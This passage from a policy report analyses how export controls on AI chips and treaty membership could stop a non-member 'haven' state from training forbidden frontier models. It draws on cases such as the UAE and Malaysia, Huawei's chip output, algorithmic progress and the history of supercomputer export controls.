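The United States had more direct control over the UAE's chips. It extended its licence requirement to the country in October 2023, and the following month the Emirati AI company G42 cut business ties with Chinese firms, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). G42 also promised to divest from Huawei. This opened the way for Microsoft to invest $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 (NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*).

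The timing makes chip access a very plausible cause. G42 gave up suppliers and investments that it had chosen for commercial reasons, and the United States could offer chips that China could not match. But G42 also wanted Microsoft's money and faced growing scrutiny from American lawmakers, and the UAE wanted closer military ties with the United States. Chip access probably would not have led a government that did not already want to be an American ally to make the same change.

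G42 received some licences under the Biden administration, then had to negotiate again when the Trump administration dropped the earlier rules. In October 2025 the United States approved chips for projects in the UAE, but only for American companies, and only after the UAE agreed to invest in the United States. G42 got its own approval in November 2025, for computing power equal to as many as 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors. If each counts as one B300, they have the TPP of about 119,000 H100s, more than the haven in the example wants. Their advantage over H100s in training would be smaller, because the B300's TPP depends on 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use less for training.

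In return, G42 had built its data centres entirely with Western hardware and separated the AI computers from other systems, such as cameras and cooling controls. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would match in the United States whatever it built in the UAE (Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42* (2025)). The UAE itself had promised to spend $1.4 trillion in the United States, using its wealth to get better terms from the supplier.

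In July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the UAE into a more trusted group of countries. The department's reasons included the UAE's export controls, its investments in the United States and its help during American operations against Iran. Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, can now receive advanced chips without a licence. G42 and its cloud company Core42 can too, but their permission expires on 6 April 2027, and they will have to apply again if they have not become American companies by then. Approved companies must still obey the rules on forbidden uses, which now include the limit on renting to Chinese customers.

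The expiry date is a cleverer form of leverage than a single licence, because G42 needs the department's continued approval to keep buying chips freely. But G42 is building a one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI in the UAE, and one gigawatt can power about 700,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. If relations broke down after the cluster was filled with chips, the UAE would have seven times as much computing power as the haven in the example.

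| | Malaysia | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|
| American control over its chips when it first acted | Most buyers needed no licence, but the United States might impose one | The United States required licences |
| Other reasons to cooperate | A threatened 25% tariff | Military ties and Microsoft's investment |
| What it conceded | Permits for moving American chips, and later a ban on serving blacklisted companies | G42 gave up Chinese ties and equipment and accepted security conditions |
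| What it kept | Chinese investment, and non-American chips outside the disclosure plan | Its own AI programme and other ties with China |
| What leaked | A restricted rack reached Shanghai, and some tenants re-exported chips | No publicly confirmed diversion from G42, though some American officials worried about its links with China |

No leak from the UAE is known, as one would expect if a few large, closely watched data centres are easier to control than 117 approved projects with many tenants. This evidence is weak, because investigators often take years to find a leak, but it might still lead a supplier coalition to prefer sending chips to a small number of sites in each country.

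### Why joining a treaty would be a harder request

The United States asked both countries to keep computing power away from others. Neither had to limit its own AI development, and the UAE made its concessions to expand its own. A treaty like Belfield's could offer a similar exchange, with added supervision. A halt would require the same governments to give up most of what they had hoped to do with the chips, so their cooperation with Washington is weak evidence of whether they would accept one.

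The commitments were also much easier to make than treaty commitments would be. Malaysia introduced its permits as an administrative measure. In the UAE, the company G42 broke with Huawei, although its chairman is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. A treaty would bind the state itself and give foreign inspectors the right to enter its data centres, including military ones. By contrast, the July 2026 rule lets the Emirati armed forces buy advanced chips without a licence.

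The American terms were also unstable. Malaysia tightened its controls in July 2025 but still faced new restrictions 16 months later. G42 met the conditions of one administration and then had to satisfy another. A government that watched this might decide that it would gain very little from concessions unless a treaty fixed the terms in advance.

Both countries also wanted chips for many years and had a lot of American business to protect. No state has yet bought its chips and then openly accepted a client whose work the suppliers forbid. The deadline of 17 February 2027 will provide a closer comparison, at least for a haven that earns its income by renting out computing, because data centres will have to choose between keeping their Chinese customers and getting American chips in future. If most of them give up the customers, a coalition could expect a commercial haven to turn away a forbidden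 client for the same reason.

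## How long control of chip supply lasts

The data centres that must choose by February between Chinese customers and American chips will feel pressure to choose the chips only while they can't get good enough ones elsewhere. Two trends could end that dependence, both for them and for a haven outside the treaty. More countries may learn to make accelerators, which would give a haven more sellers. Developers may also learn to train the same model with fewer operations, so a haven would need fewer chips. A coalition can slow the spread of chip-making by withholding machines and materials, but new training methods are harder to contain because they spread through papers, code and people.

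### How many accelerators China can make

China leads the spread of chip-making beyond the American-led supply chain. Epoch AI's central estimate is that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Those chips equal about 880,000 H100s in computing power, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia will ship. That puts China far behind in a race with American companies, but it is almost nine times what the haven in the example wants.

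Epoch AI reached its total by working out how many chips each source of memory could support.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Where the memory comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower kind than HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | HBM that Huawei stockpiled before the American ban or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

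Chinese firms bought roughly 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the last months before the American ban took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. On that estimate, the ban will have taken about two years to have its full effect. A treaty coalition that negotiated in public for a year before restricting memory would probably face a similar delay.

Huawei will then depend on Chinese HBM and whatever it can smuggle. Epoch AI thinks that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Production could grow much faster after that, reaching 12 to 18 million in 2030 in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory makers. The haven's order of 100,000 would take about 10% of the 2028 total but less than 1% of the 2030 total.

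| Year | Huawei's output in H100-equivalents | Assumption | Share needed for the haven's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 880,000 | All sources of memory | 11% |
| 2028 | About 1 million | Chinese HBM only | 10% |
| 2030 | 12 to 18 million | Chinese memory makers expand very fast | 0.6–0.8% |

The 2028 figure is probably too low, because it leaves out smuggled memory and chips like the 950PR that don't use HBM. The 2030 figure may be too high, because it assumes Chinese factories will start 2 million memory wafers a month, while one forecast Epoch AI cites is 1.4 million. Still, supplying a haven would be a sacrifice for Huawei over the next two years but could be a minor order by the end of the decade.

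The United States could bring that date forward by selling chips to China. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that if it sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. These sales could help the haven even if none of the chips reached it, because Chinese companies that could buy H200s would want fewer Ascends, leaving Huawei with more to export.

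### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

A single site in Inner Mongolia gives a better idea of what Chinese chips could do for a haven than national totals do. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the computing power of this Huawei campus from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on the roofs, calculated how much heat these could remain able to remove, and used that to estimate how much electricity the computers inside could use. Blurred colours over some of the cooling fans suggested that the fans were turning and the buildings were in use. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming a four-month delay between sale and installation, to judge which chips were installed.

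Cottier and Bye's estimate for Horinger is about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equal to 81,000 H100s. This is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The estimate is rough, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. They searched China's main data-centre regions and found only two other sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

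Huawei's Horinger data centre will probably fall further behind the largest AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that it will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by February 2028. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, the largest would have about 5 million H100-equivalents by February 2028, and Horinger would have less than 3% of that.

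But the haven in the example doesn't need to match Colossus 2. At 40% of peak speed, 81,000 H100-equivalents would finish the haven's training run in 111 days instead of 90. China's best data centres can be far behind the American frontier and still be large enough to train the model that a treaty forbids.

A copy of Horinger would cost the haven more than a comparable cluster of Nvidia chips and would be harder to power. Epoch AI estimates that the site has cost $6.4 billion in capital so far and that its computers need 170 megawatts. At the same rates, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost $7.9 billion and need 210 megawatts, excluding cooling. Huawei also took almost three years from clearing the land to running the third building, though a haven could go faster if it already had an empty data centre.

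Training on Ascend chips is also difficult. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek plans to run models on its 160,000 Ascend 950DTs but has no current plan to train on them, TechNode (2026) reports. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 language models that Chinese developers trained from 2017 to 2024 and found that more than 90% were trained on Western hardware. They also found that Huawei's own disclosed training runs used only several thousand chips. A small haven would have fewer good engineers than DeepSeek and less claim on Huawei's help, but several thousand Ascends would still be enough to break a strict halt.

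### Process technology and lithography

Huawei's chips are weaker partly because SMIC, which makes them, can't fit as many transistors into the same area as TSMC. SMIC's best process in mass production packs 113 million into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's next chips packs 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead until at least 2030, because SMIC can't buy EUV machines. To print fine patterns with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, SMIC has to expose the same layer several times, which takes longer and gives more chances for error.

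Errors limit how large a chip SMIC can make economically. Defects fall more or less at random on a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. A simple model is:

usable share of dies = e^(−defects per square millimetre × area of the die)

Epoch AI uses a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres to illustrate how the share of usable dies falls as they get larger. If 70% of those chips worked, the same density of defects would leave only 12% of dies usable at 800 square millimetres, near the largest size that the machines can print. Huawei reduced the dies in its accelerators from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the 950. On the same assumption, this would raise the usable share from 18% to 35%. The smaller dies make each chip weaker, so the haven would have to buy more chips.

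Huawei hopes to get round the limit by stacking layers of processor circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips, which are small and produce little heat, and plans to use the technique in accelerators from 2030. Suppliers could make this harder by withholding the machines that align and bond the layers. Most of these machines come from European firms, and current export controls do not cover them. China's share of sales at one of these firms, the Dutch company Besi, rose from about 27% in early 2025 to 45% in the last quarter.

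China has also begun to make its own deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines. A state-owned company in Shanghai planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. The machines need more testing and are far from matching ASML's. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares five machines a year with ASML's 130.

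One or two DUV machines might be enough to fill the haven's order, though even five would do little for China's chip industry. To match 100,000 H100s, the haven would need about 200,000 Ascend 950DTs, each with two processor dies. If 35% of the dies were usable, SMIC would get around 50 good dies from each wafer and need 8,000 wafers. If each wafer had to go through a DUV machine 60 times, one machine that exposed 100 wafers an hour and ran half the time could process them all in about 13 months. The number of passes and the machine's speed are guesses, but this estimate would have to be many times too low for lithography to stop an order of this size. SMIC also still has the machines that ASML sold it. A shortage of HBM is much more likely to delay the order.

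An independent Chinese EUV industry is further away. James reports that China's prototype EUV machine has made no chips. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that a Chinese start-up has demonstrated a light source of more than 15 watts, which would need another three to five years before commercial use. ASML's early machines had light sources of up to 11 watts in 2012, and the first phone chips made with EUV reached customers in 2019. China can learn from ASML's work, but the start-up appears to measure its light before losses that ASML's figure accounts for, and it hasn't yet built the rest of the machine. China seems more likely to have an EUV industry in the early 2030s than by 2030.

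No other country is close to repeating China's progress in chip-making. If China joined the treaty, the spread of chip-making would probably do little to help a haven for a decade or more. If China stayed outside, members could rely on a shortage of Chinese accelerators until about 2028, and with less confidence until 2030.

### The falling compute requirement

Better training methods may weaken the coalition's leverage sooner than Chinese chip factories do. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, analyzed more than 200 test results for language models published between 2012 and 2023. It estimated that better methods halved the compute needed for a given score about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho, Jean-Stanislas Denain and colleagues, put many tests on one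 scale and estimated a faster reduction, roughly sixfold a year.

If the rate stays constant, the time until a smaller amount of compute gives the same result is:

years = log(compute needed now ÷ compute needed later) ÷ log(yearly factor)

Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations. The MIRI draft bans new training at 10^24, so the compute needed to reproduce a result of that size would have to fall 500-fold to reach the ban's threshold. That would take 5.7 years if the requirement falls threefold a year and 3.5 years if it falls sixfold. The table adds Barnett's highest estimate and an assumed slower rate for a treaty that restricts research. Its last column shows how many H100s, running at 40% of peak speed, could reproduce the result in ninety days after three years of progress. Today, doing so in ninety days would take about 161,000 H100s.

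| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until 10^24 operations are enough | H100s needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (assumed, under research limits) | 15.3 | 48,000 |
| Threefold | 5.7 | 6,000 |
| Sixfold | 3.5 | 740 |
| 60-fold | 1.5 | Less than one |

The last row is hard to believe. A 60-fold fall might happen in one good year, or for one kind of task, but a single H100 is very unlikely to match Grok 4's training after three years. The other rows carry a milder version of this risk, because they also extend a trend far beyond the measured period.

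The threefold estimate is uncertain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gave a 95% range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time. A 500-fold fall takes about nine halvings, so it could take from under four years to more than ten. The researchers also had to separate the effects of better methods from those of more compute, although developers usually introduced the two together.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, gives a more basic reason to doubt that a haven would benefit at the average rate. Gundlach's team trained small models with and without the main inventions of the previous decade. The inventions explained less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, although earlier work had implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Much of the difference came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older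 designs grows with compute. Progress for small models was therefore much slower than the usual figure suggests, and a haven with a thousand chips may get less from new methods than a laboratory with a hundred thousand.

Developers also improve small models by training them on the answers of larger ones, and it is hard to tell from test scores how much of the improvement comes from this and how much from better methods. A haven could use the large models that exist when the treaty begins, but it would have no larger ones to train its small models on if members had stopped building them.

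How fast the requirement falls under a treaty would depend on what the treaty restricts. Under Belfield's plan, members would keep building advanced models and presumably publish some of their methods, so the recent rates are a fair starting point. The MIRI draft would limit research, so a haven would have to make most advances itself, which should slow progress a great deal. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, progress would slow most for people who can run only small experiments.

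Progress would probably not stop. Researchers have already published more ideas than developers have tried in large models, and a haven could test the untried ones. Very small training runs would also stay legal in member states, so some experiments would continue there. AI systems that can do research would help a haven too, if it had enough chips to run them. The assumed 1.5-fold rate is a guess about how these effects would balance.

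The effects of the two trends multiply. If the compute a haven needs falls threefold a year while the number of chips it can obtain doubles, the gap between them shrinks sixfold a year. A 500-fold gap then closes in 3.5 years, instead of the 5.7 it would take if the number of chips stayed constant. So even members who think better methods are the greater danger have reason to restrict China's supply of memory.

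### Supercomputer controls and India

The United States and Japan once controlled the supply of supercomputers in much the same way. In the mid-1980s, a few companies in the two countries, including Cray Research, Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC, made nearly all of them. The two governments agreed to coordinate their export controls and to require buyers in many countries to accept safeguards.

India wanted a two-processor Cray X-MP supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. American officials worried that Indian scientists would also use it to design nuclear weapons and missiles. In 1987, after long negotiations, the United States approved a one-processor version for a weather centre in New Delhi. India agreed not to use it for weapons work, and accepted limits on who could use it and monitoring of what they ran.

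The Indian government did not want to depend on such permissions, so in 1988 it founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, in Pune, to build a supercomputer from many small processors working in parallel. The centre presented its first machine, the 256-processor PARAM 8000, in 1991. In theory it could do about a billion operations a second, roughly four times the peak of the Cray that India had received. Weather programs written for a Cray would have run well below the PARAM's theoretical speed, because programmers had to divide the work among the processors.

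India built the PARAM 8000 in those three years without learning to make supercomputer processors. The machine used transputers, which the British company Inmos sold commercially, and later PARAM machines used American processors from Intel and Sun. A small haven could likewise try to use parts that nobody is withholding, such as gaming cards. This would be harder than it was for India, because suppliers can restrict the most powerful cards too and a leading AI model needs a great many of them.

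Mass-produced processors soon made the controls hard to maintain everywhere. *Building on the Basics* (1995), a study for the US government by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, proposed that any limit on exports of fast computers be set above the performance of machines too small, cheap and common to control, and below the performance that important military work required. If common machines became powerful enough for that work, no useful limit would remain.

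The United States kept raising its speed limit for computer exports as ordinary computers improved. In 1991 it defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of at least 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and in 1994 it raised the figure to 1,500. From 1996, civilian buyers in the group of countries that included India could generally import machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without an individual licence. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer as powerful enough for the American government to restrict its export. By 2002 the limit was 190,000 MTOPS. The rules of 1991 and 2002 differed in other ways, but the permitted speed rose almost a thousandfold between those years, doubling about every 13 months.

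Foreign competition only partly explains why the United States relaxed its controls on supercomputer exports. *National Security Issues and Foreign Availability for High Performance Computer Exports* (1998), a US General Accounting Office report, found that American companies still dominated the market and that the machines built in India, China and Russia had limited capabilities. American manufacturers also wanted to sell abroad, and the government could assume that its own laboratories would always have faster machines. India's PARAM supercomputer therefore does not prove, as some sceptics claim, that a denied buyer will soon catch up.

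An AI treaty would have less freedom to set its limits than the United States had with its export limits. A government that wants to stay ahead can raise its export limit every few years and keep the same lead, but a treaty that forbids a dangerous result has to lower its limit as training methods improve, because less computing power is then needed to produce that result. Meanwhile, the computing power of common machines keeps rising. By Goodman's test, control of chips fails once common machines reach the treaty's limit.

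Supplying the Cray also gained the United States little influence over India's nuclear policy. India accepted conditions on that one computer, but it did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1998 it tested nuclear weapons. A nuclear arsenal was worth more to India than access to a computer for weather forecasting. Fast computers help weapons designers, but the first nuclear powers had built their weapons without them.

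### When to make the offer

Proposals to trade chips for treaty membership have to allow for the buyer's prospects of getting them some other way. A simple model can illustrate this. Suppose a state gains v a year from the coalition's chips until alternatives arrive in T years. In return it accepts a commitment that costs it c a year for D years. If it keeps its word and does not discount the future, it joins when:

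v × T > c × D

With v = 3, c = 1 and D = 10 years, the state joins only if it expects alternatives to take more than 3.3 years. These values are invented and the units are arbitrary. The model is useful for showing which changes matter.

With v at 3 and c at 1, each year that suppliers delay takes three years off the longest commitment they can get. A state that expects to wait four years for alternatives would accept a commitment of almost twelve years. A year later it would accept less than nine, and a year after that less than six. Suppliers could make up for some of this loss by offering more chips, asking for lighter duties or making the alternatives take longer to arrive.

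The government in the example could eventually do without a new supplier if it could smuggle in 1,000 H100s. In ninety days, those chips could do a hundredth of the example run, so they would be enough once better methods had cut the compute needed by a factor of 100. That would take 4.2 years if the compute needed fell threefold each year, and 2.6 years if it fell sixfold. With the example's invented values, the government would accept the treaty at the slower rate and refuse it at the faster one. The published estimates of the rate differ too much to predict whether a state this close to the threshold would accept.

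A state that wants chips for its whole economy would weigh an offer differently. A thousand smuggled chips would not replace a steady supply, and the value of that supply may rise over time as better methods make each chip more useful. The state's decision would depend mostly on how many chips it expected Huawei to supply. If it expected Chinese chips to be plentiful in 2030, an offer at the start of 2027 would give it up to four years of benefit, while an offer in 2029 would give it no more than two.

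Suppliers may still do better to wait. A government might believe Huawei's plans and expect alternatives in two years when four is more realistic. If Huawei then missed its targets, the government would see that it needed the coalition's chips for longer than it had thought. The end of the HBM stockpile could make this clear in 2027. Suppliers may also want to wait for chips whose location can be verified or that need regular permission to run, since these would make it harder for a state to break its promise. A country that does not yet have power for a data centre gains little from immediate delivery, though it might still value a promise of later delivery.

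None of these reasons applies to a country that can still order chips freely, so suppliers should require licences before taking their time over an offer.

The type of treaty changes the answer more than a year or two of delay does. A halt would make chips less useful to a member and the commitment more burdensome. If it lowered v to 2 and raised c to 2, the state would agree to a ten-year commitment only if alternatives were more than ten years away. With China outside the treaty, such a long wait for alternatives looks very unlikely.

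The model also assumes that the state keeps its promise after the benefit has ended. If alternatives arrive four years into a ten-year commitment, the state faces six more years of costs and gains nothing further from the coalition's chips. A government that could leave freely would do so then. To keep it in, the coalition would need a penalty for leaving, or some other benefit of staying, worth more than 6 in the units of the example.

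## What treaty membership provides that control of chips does not

A government that stays outside the treaty keeps a good deal of freedom even if it never finds another source of chips. Suppose the coalition closes every route to accelerators before the haven in the example buys any, leaving the country with only the 16 H100s its university already owned. Those chips would need about 1,500 years to finish the firm's training run, but the government can still offer the firm several other things that a treaty member would have to refuse.

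### What a country can do with 16 chips

A state outside the treaty could give researchers a place to work on better training methods even if it had few chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 improvements that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much computing power their inventors used. Researchers limited to either eight H100s or the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model, could still have made half of them. Training GPT-2 took roughly 2 × 10^21 operations, a fifth of the level at which the MIRI draft requires a report. Even in a member state, a small team could therefore do similar experiments without telling anyone, unless the treaty restricted the research as well as the chips.

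Half of the improvements may provide much less than half of the total benefit. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the past gain came from a design whose advantage grows with compute. The haven could not test such ideas at full size. Barnett also found that among improvements that took significant compute, the amount needed doubled each year, so a haven with a fixed 16 chips would probably contribute less over time. But *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that some advances need little compute, and that even the strictest hardware controls would not stop language models from improving. It also notes that few governments monitor research on algorithms, because of the political and practical difficulties.

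Good researchers would be harder to get than eight chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably a few hundred are critical to frontier work. They cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon research lab, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. Hiring 50 people of that quality at an assumed $10 million a year each would cost the haven $500 million a year, a sixth of what it had planned to spend on chips.

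Engineers in the haven could also design AI chips, using ordinary computers and commercial software. The coalition's control of supply works well against this, because a chip design is of little use without a factory. The designers could sell their work to a chip maker outside the coalition, but if China had joined, hardly any capable chip makers would remain outside.

Running a published model takes far less hardware than training one. Barnett puts the weights of the largest published models at about one terabyte, which fits in the 1.28 terabytes of memory on 16 H100s. The university could run one copy for a research group, though not for the whole country. It could also modify the model, since in six months its chips could perform 10^23 operations, the most that the MIRI draft allows for further training of an existing model. This would give the haven little advantage while members could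 lawfully run the same model. It would matter if somebody published a model so dangerous that members restricted its use, and a ban on new chips would then come too late.

A haven needs no AI chips to shelter the firm itself. The firm could register there, pay its staff there and keep its money and model weights out of reach of its home country's courts. Chip makers could not make this difficult, though foreign banks could.

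### What a government adds by joining

| What a member provides | What it adds to control of chips | What other members can do if the state refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Inspectors can enter a building and check what its chips are doing | Watch from satellites |
| Chip declarations | Owners have to report chips they already have | Estimate the stock from the makers' sales records |
| Customs enforcement | Officers at the border can stop chips and share shipping records | Check goods at ports in member states |
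| Prosecution | Police can search offices, and courts can punish firms and people | Charge their own citizens and companies |
| Limits on research | Officials can interview researchers and place auditors in laboratories | Recruit informants, and forbid their own citizens to help |

The smaller the project, the more members need the host country's help to find it. Scher and colleagues rate satellites as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents, somewhat useful for 1,000 and no use for 100. For clusters of 100, a government's best methods at home include compulsory reporting, inspections and undercover police who pose as buyers or sellers. Members could not order any of these in the host country. They could still consult the chip makers' sales records, which are useful even for small clusters, but a used chip may have changed owners several times since then.

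Inspectors could also look for signs of forbidden research in the training runs that the treaty permits. Under the MIRI draft, they would check that medium-sized runs used only approved methods. If a run used a new method, somebody had probably done restricted research to develop it. A haven outside the treaty would not submit its runs for this check, so researchers there could use whatever methods they had invented.

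Inspectors would still have limited access to a state that joined. The MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, and the country must approve the inspectors. The Executive Council must also approve inspections by consensus, so either the United States or China could block one to protect a friendly country. Barnett warns that governments may keep inspectors out of military data centres and secret research programmes. Inspectors can count chips much more reliably than copies of a file, and Barnett also warns that a state that deleted a dangerous model might be unable to prove that no copies remained.

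### Duties that follow people and companies

Members can restrict some of the activity in a haven through the people and companies that came from their own territory. The MIRI draft forbids members to fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research, or to supply tools for it. The ban is deliberately broad so that nobody can evade it by dividing the work between countries. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires an employee in another to operate chips in a third. Each government would be responsible for the part in its own country, so if the chips were in the haven, the other two governments could still stop the company and the employee.

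According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, these duties would still apply to people who moved abroad, and researchers who moved to a non-member state to escape the rules would risk arrest. The text of the draft is less clear, because it requires each member to prevent prohibited research by anyone "within its jurisdiction", which may not cover a citizen who has emigrated. The Chemical Weapons Convention explicitly requires each member to apply its criminal law to its own citizens wherever they are, and an AI treaty could copy that clause.

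The United States already regulates some technical work by its citizens abroad. In October 2022 it began requiring them to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if the work involved no American equipment. ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China while it studied the rule. American law also treats giving controlled technical knowledge to a foreigner as an export, even within the United States. Members could use a similar rule to stop a laboratory from training the haven's engineers.

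Governments can prosecute people who help a hostile state, even if they only give advice. In 2019 the American programmer Virgil Griffith spoke at a cryptocurrency conference in North Korea. US agents arrested him at Los Angeles airport that November, and in 2022 a judge sentenced him to more than five years in prison for conspiring to break sanctions. Prosecutors could convict him without North Korea's cooperation, but only because he came within reach of American police.

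A researcher who meant to stay in a haven outside the treaty would have less to fear. The haven could refuse to extradite her and give her a passport. Her old government could still freeze her property at home and ask other treaty members to arrest her if she travelled, which would deter many people with families abroad. But the government could do little to a researcher who had already moved her family and savings.

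The duties would not bind the haven's own citizens or people from other non-member states either. A member could punish a company based in its territory for what a foreign subsidiary did, but the founders might sell the subsidiary to a local owner. Prosecutors would then have to prove that the original company still controlled it, and the documents would be in a country that does not have to hand them over.

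Some members might struggle to apply the research limits even at home. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the Constitution allowed such a ban. A researcher who published a new training method could raise the same question, and anyone in the haven could read the method while the judges considered the case.

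Paying researchers to stay may work better than threatening them. In 1994 the United States, Russia and others set up a centre that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, to make them less tempted to sell their skills. The MIRI team propose funded jobs in safer research for former AI developers, partly so that a haven would have to pay more to hire them. Their draft also offers asylum to people who report dangerous work, so an engineer who reported such work in a haven would have somewhere to go.

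### Which states a treaty needs

The table sorts states by how much their staying outside would harm a treaty. Many fit more than one group and should count in the highest.

| Group | Examples | What members lose if these states stay out | Whether members could manage without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of AI hardware and its inputs | United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands | Control of new supply | Not without the United States and China, and only with difficulty without the others |
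| Holders of large chip stocks | United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | Knowledge of what existing chips are doing | No, if the stock is large enough for a forbidden run |
| Trading and hosting centres | Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | Records of resales and of who rents chips | For a time, by restricting what they can buy |
| All others | Most of the world's countries | Access to small sites, and authority over their citizens | Mostly, while they have few chips |

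A "large" stock of chips means around 32,000 H100s under Belfield's plan, but only about 320 under the MIRI draft. At the lower figure, a country with one good university supercomputer could count as having a large stock. A strict halt therefore needs many more members than a treaty that supervises only the largest training runs.

Existing alliances are a poor guide to which countries matter most for controlling chips. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines when and how an AI treaty should end, and assumes for that purpose that the NATO countries and China have signed, while states less able to develop frontier AI may have stayed out. This membership would include Albania and Montenegro but not Taiwan, South Korea or Japan. Finke expects members to press other states to join. A coalition that wanted to control chips would have to start with Taiwan, South Korea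 and Japan.

Sorting states by their hardware also leaves out their AI researchers. A country with few chips may have excellent ones, and if it stayed outside the treaty, they could work in the haven without breaking any law at home. Members would have to rely on visa bans and job offers to discourage them.

### Whether to leave the other states outside

Scher and Thiergart give the best reason for leaving most countries out of the treaty at first. Verification requires some help from the governments it covers, but fewer governments have to take part if export controls keep AI chips concentrated in a few countries. Negotiators could then settle terms with perhaps twenty states before approaching the other 170 or so. Each year saved would leave fewer chips uncounted. Delaying membership for most countries would also avoid supplying chips to a small member state that later withdrew.

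The MIRI team point out that members have to monitor every state that stays outside, with fewer members to share the expense. Cost may also make small countries hesitate to join, since they have small budgets and little intelligence capacity. The membership fee need not be a serious obstacle. The If Anyone Builds It draft bases contributions on the United Nations scale, whose lowest rate is 0.001% of the budget. If the treaty's agency spent $1 billion a year and used the same minimum, the poorest members would each pay $10,000 a year. Setting up a chip register and an office to keep track of researchers would cost them more. Monitoring a country with hardly any chips should be fairly cheap, because satellites already pass over it.

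Leaving countries outside the treaty becomes much riskier if a member uses one of them to cheat. A ministry in a member state could secretly fund a laboratory there and send 30 researchers. If the chip controls held, the laboratory could not train a large model, but it could develop and test new methods on 16 chips. The researchers could then bring the methods home. Their government, which would already have a large stock of chips, could leave the treaty and start training with a better method than anyone expected. The ministry would have broken its duty not to assist such research, but the evidence would be in a building that inspectors could not enter.

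Members might abandon the treaty because they suspect another member of having a secret partner abroad, even if the suspicion is false. If inspectors find nothing in China, American officials can still wonder about a Chinese-funded institute in a country that never signed, and Chinese officials can wonder about an American-funded one. Members can prove what happens on their own territory much more easily than they can prove that they have no such partner.

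A non-member could also lead members to leave the treaty by openly catching up. Finke thinks that if an outsider gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members had, a member might claim that circumstances had fundamentally changed, which international law sometimes accepts as grounds for leaving a treaty. He imagines a lagging non-member that has obtained enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so he recommends that members be able to withdraw at four months' notice.

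Finke recommends that members give four months' notice before leaving the treaty, while the MIRI draft requires twelve. Suppose a haven outside the treaty took four months to build a data centre and ninety days to train a model, and a member gave notice when construction began. Under Finke's rule, the member could begin its own training just as the haven's run started. Under MIRI's, it would have to wait until about five months after that run finished, which a frightened government is unlikely to do. However, the shorter period would give inspectors only four months to remove or disable the departing state's chips, and would make it easier to leave for a bad reason. Finke's recommendation assumes that members cannot reliably prevent or predict an outsider's purchases of computing power. If supply controls worked as well as this section supposes, a longer notice period would be safer.

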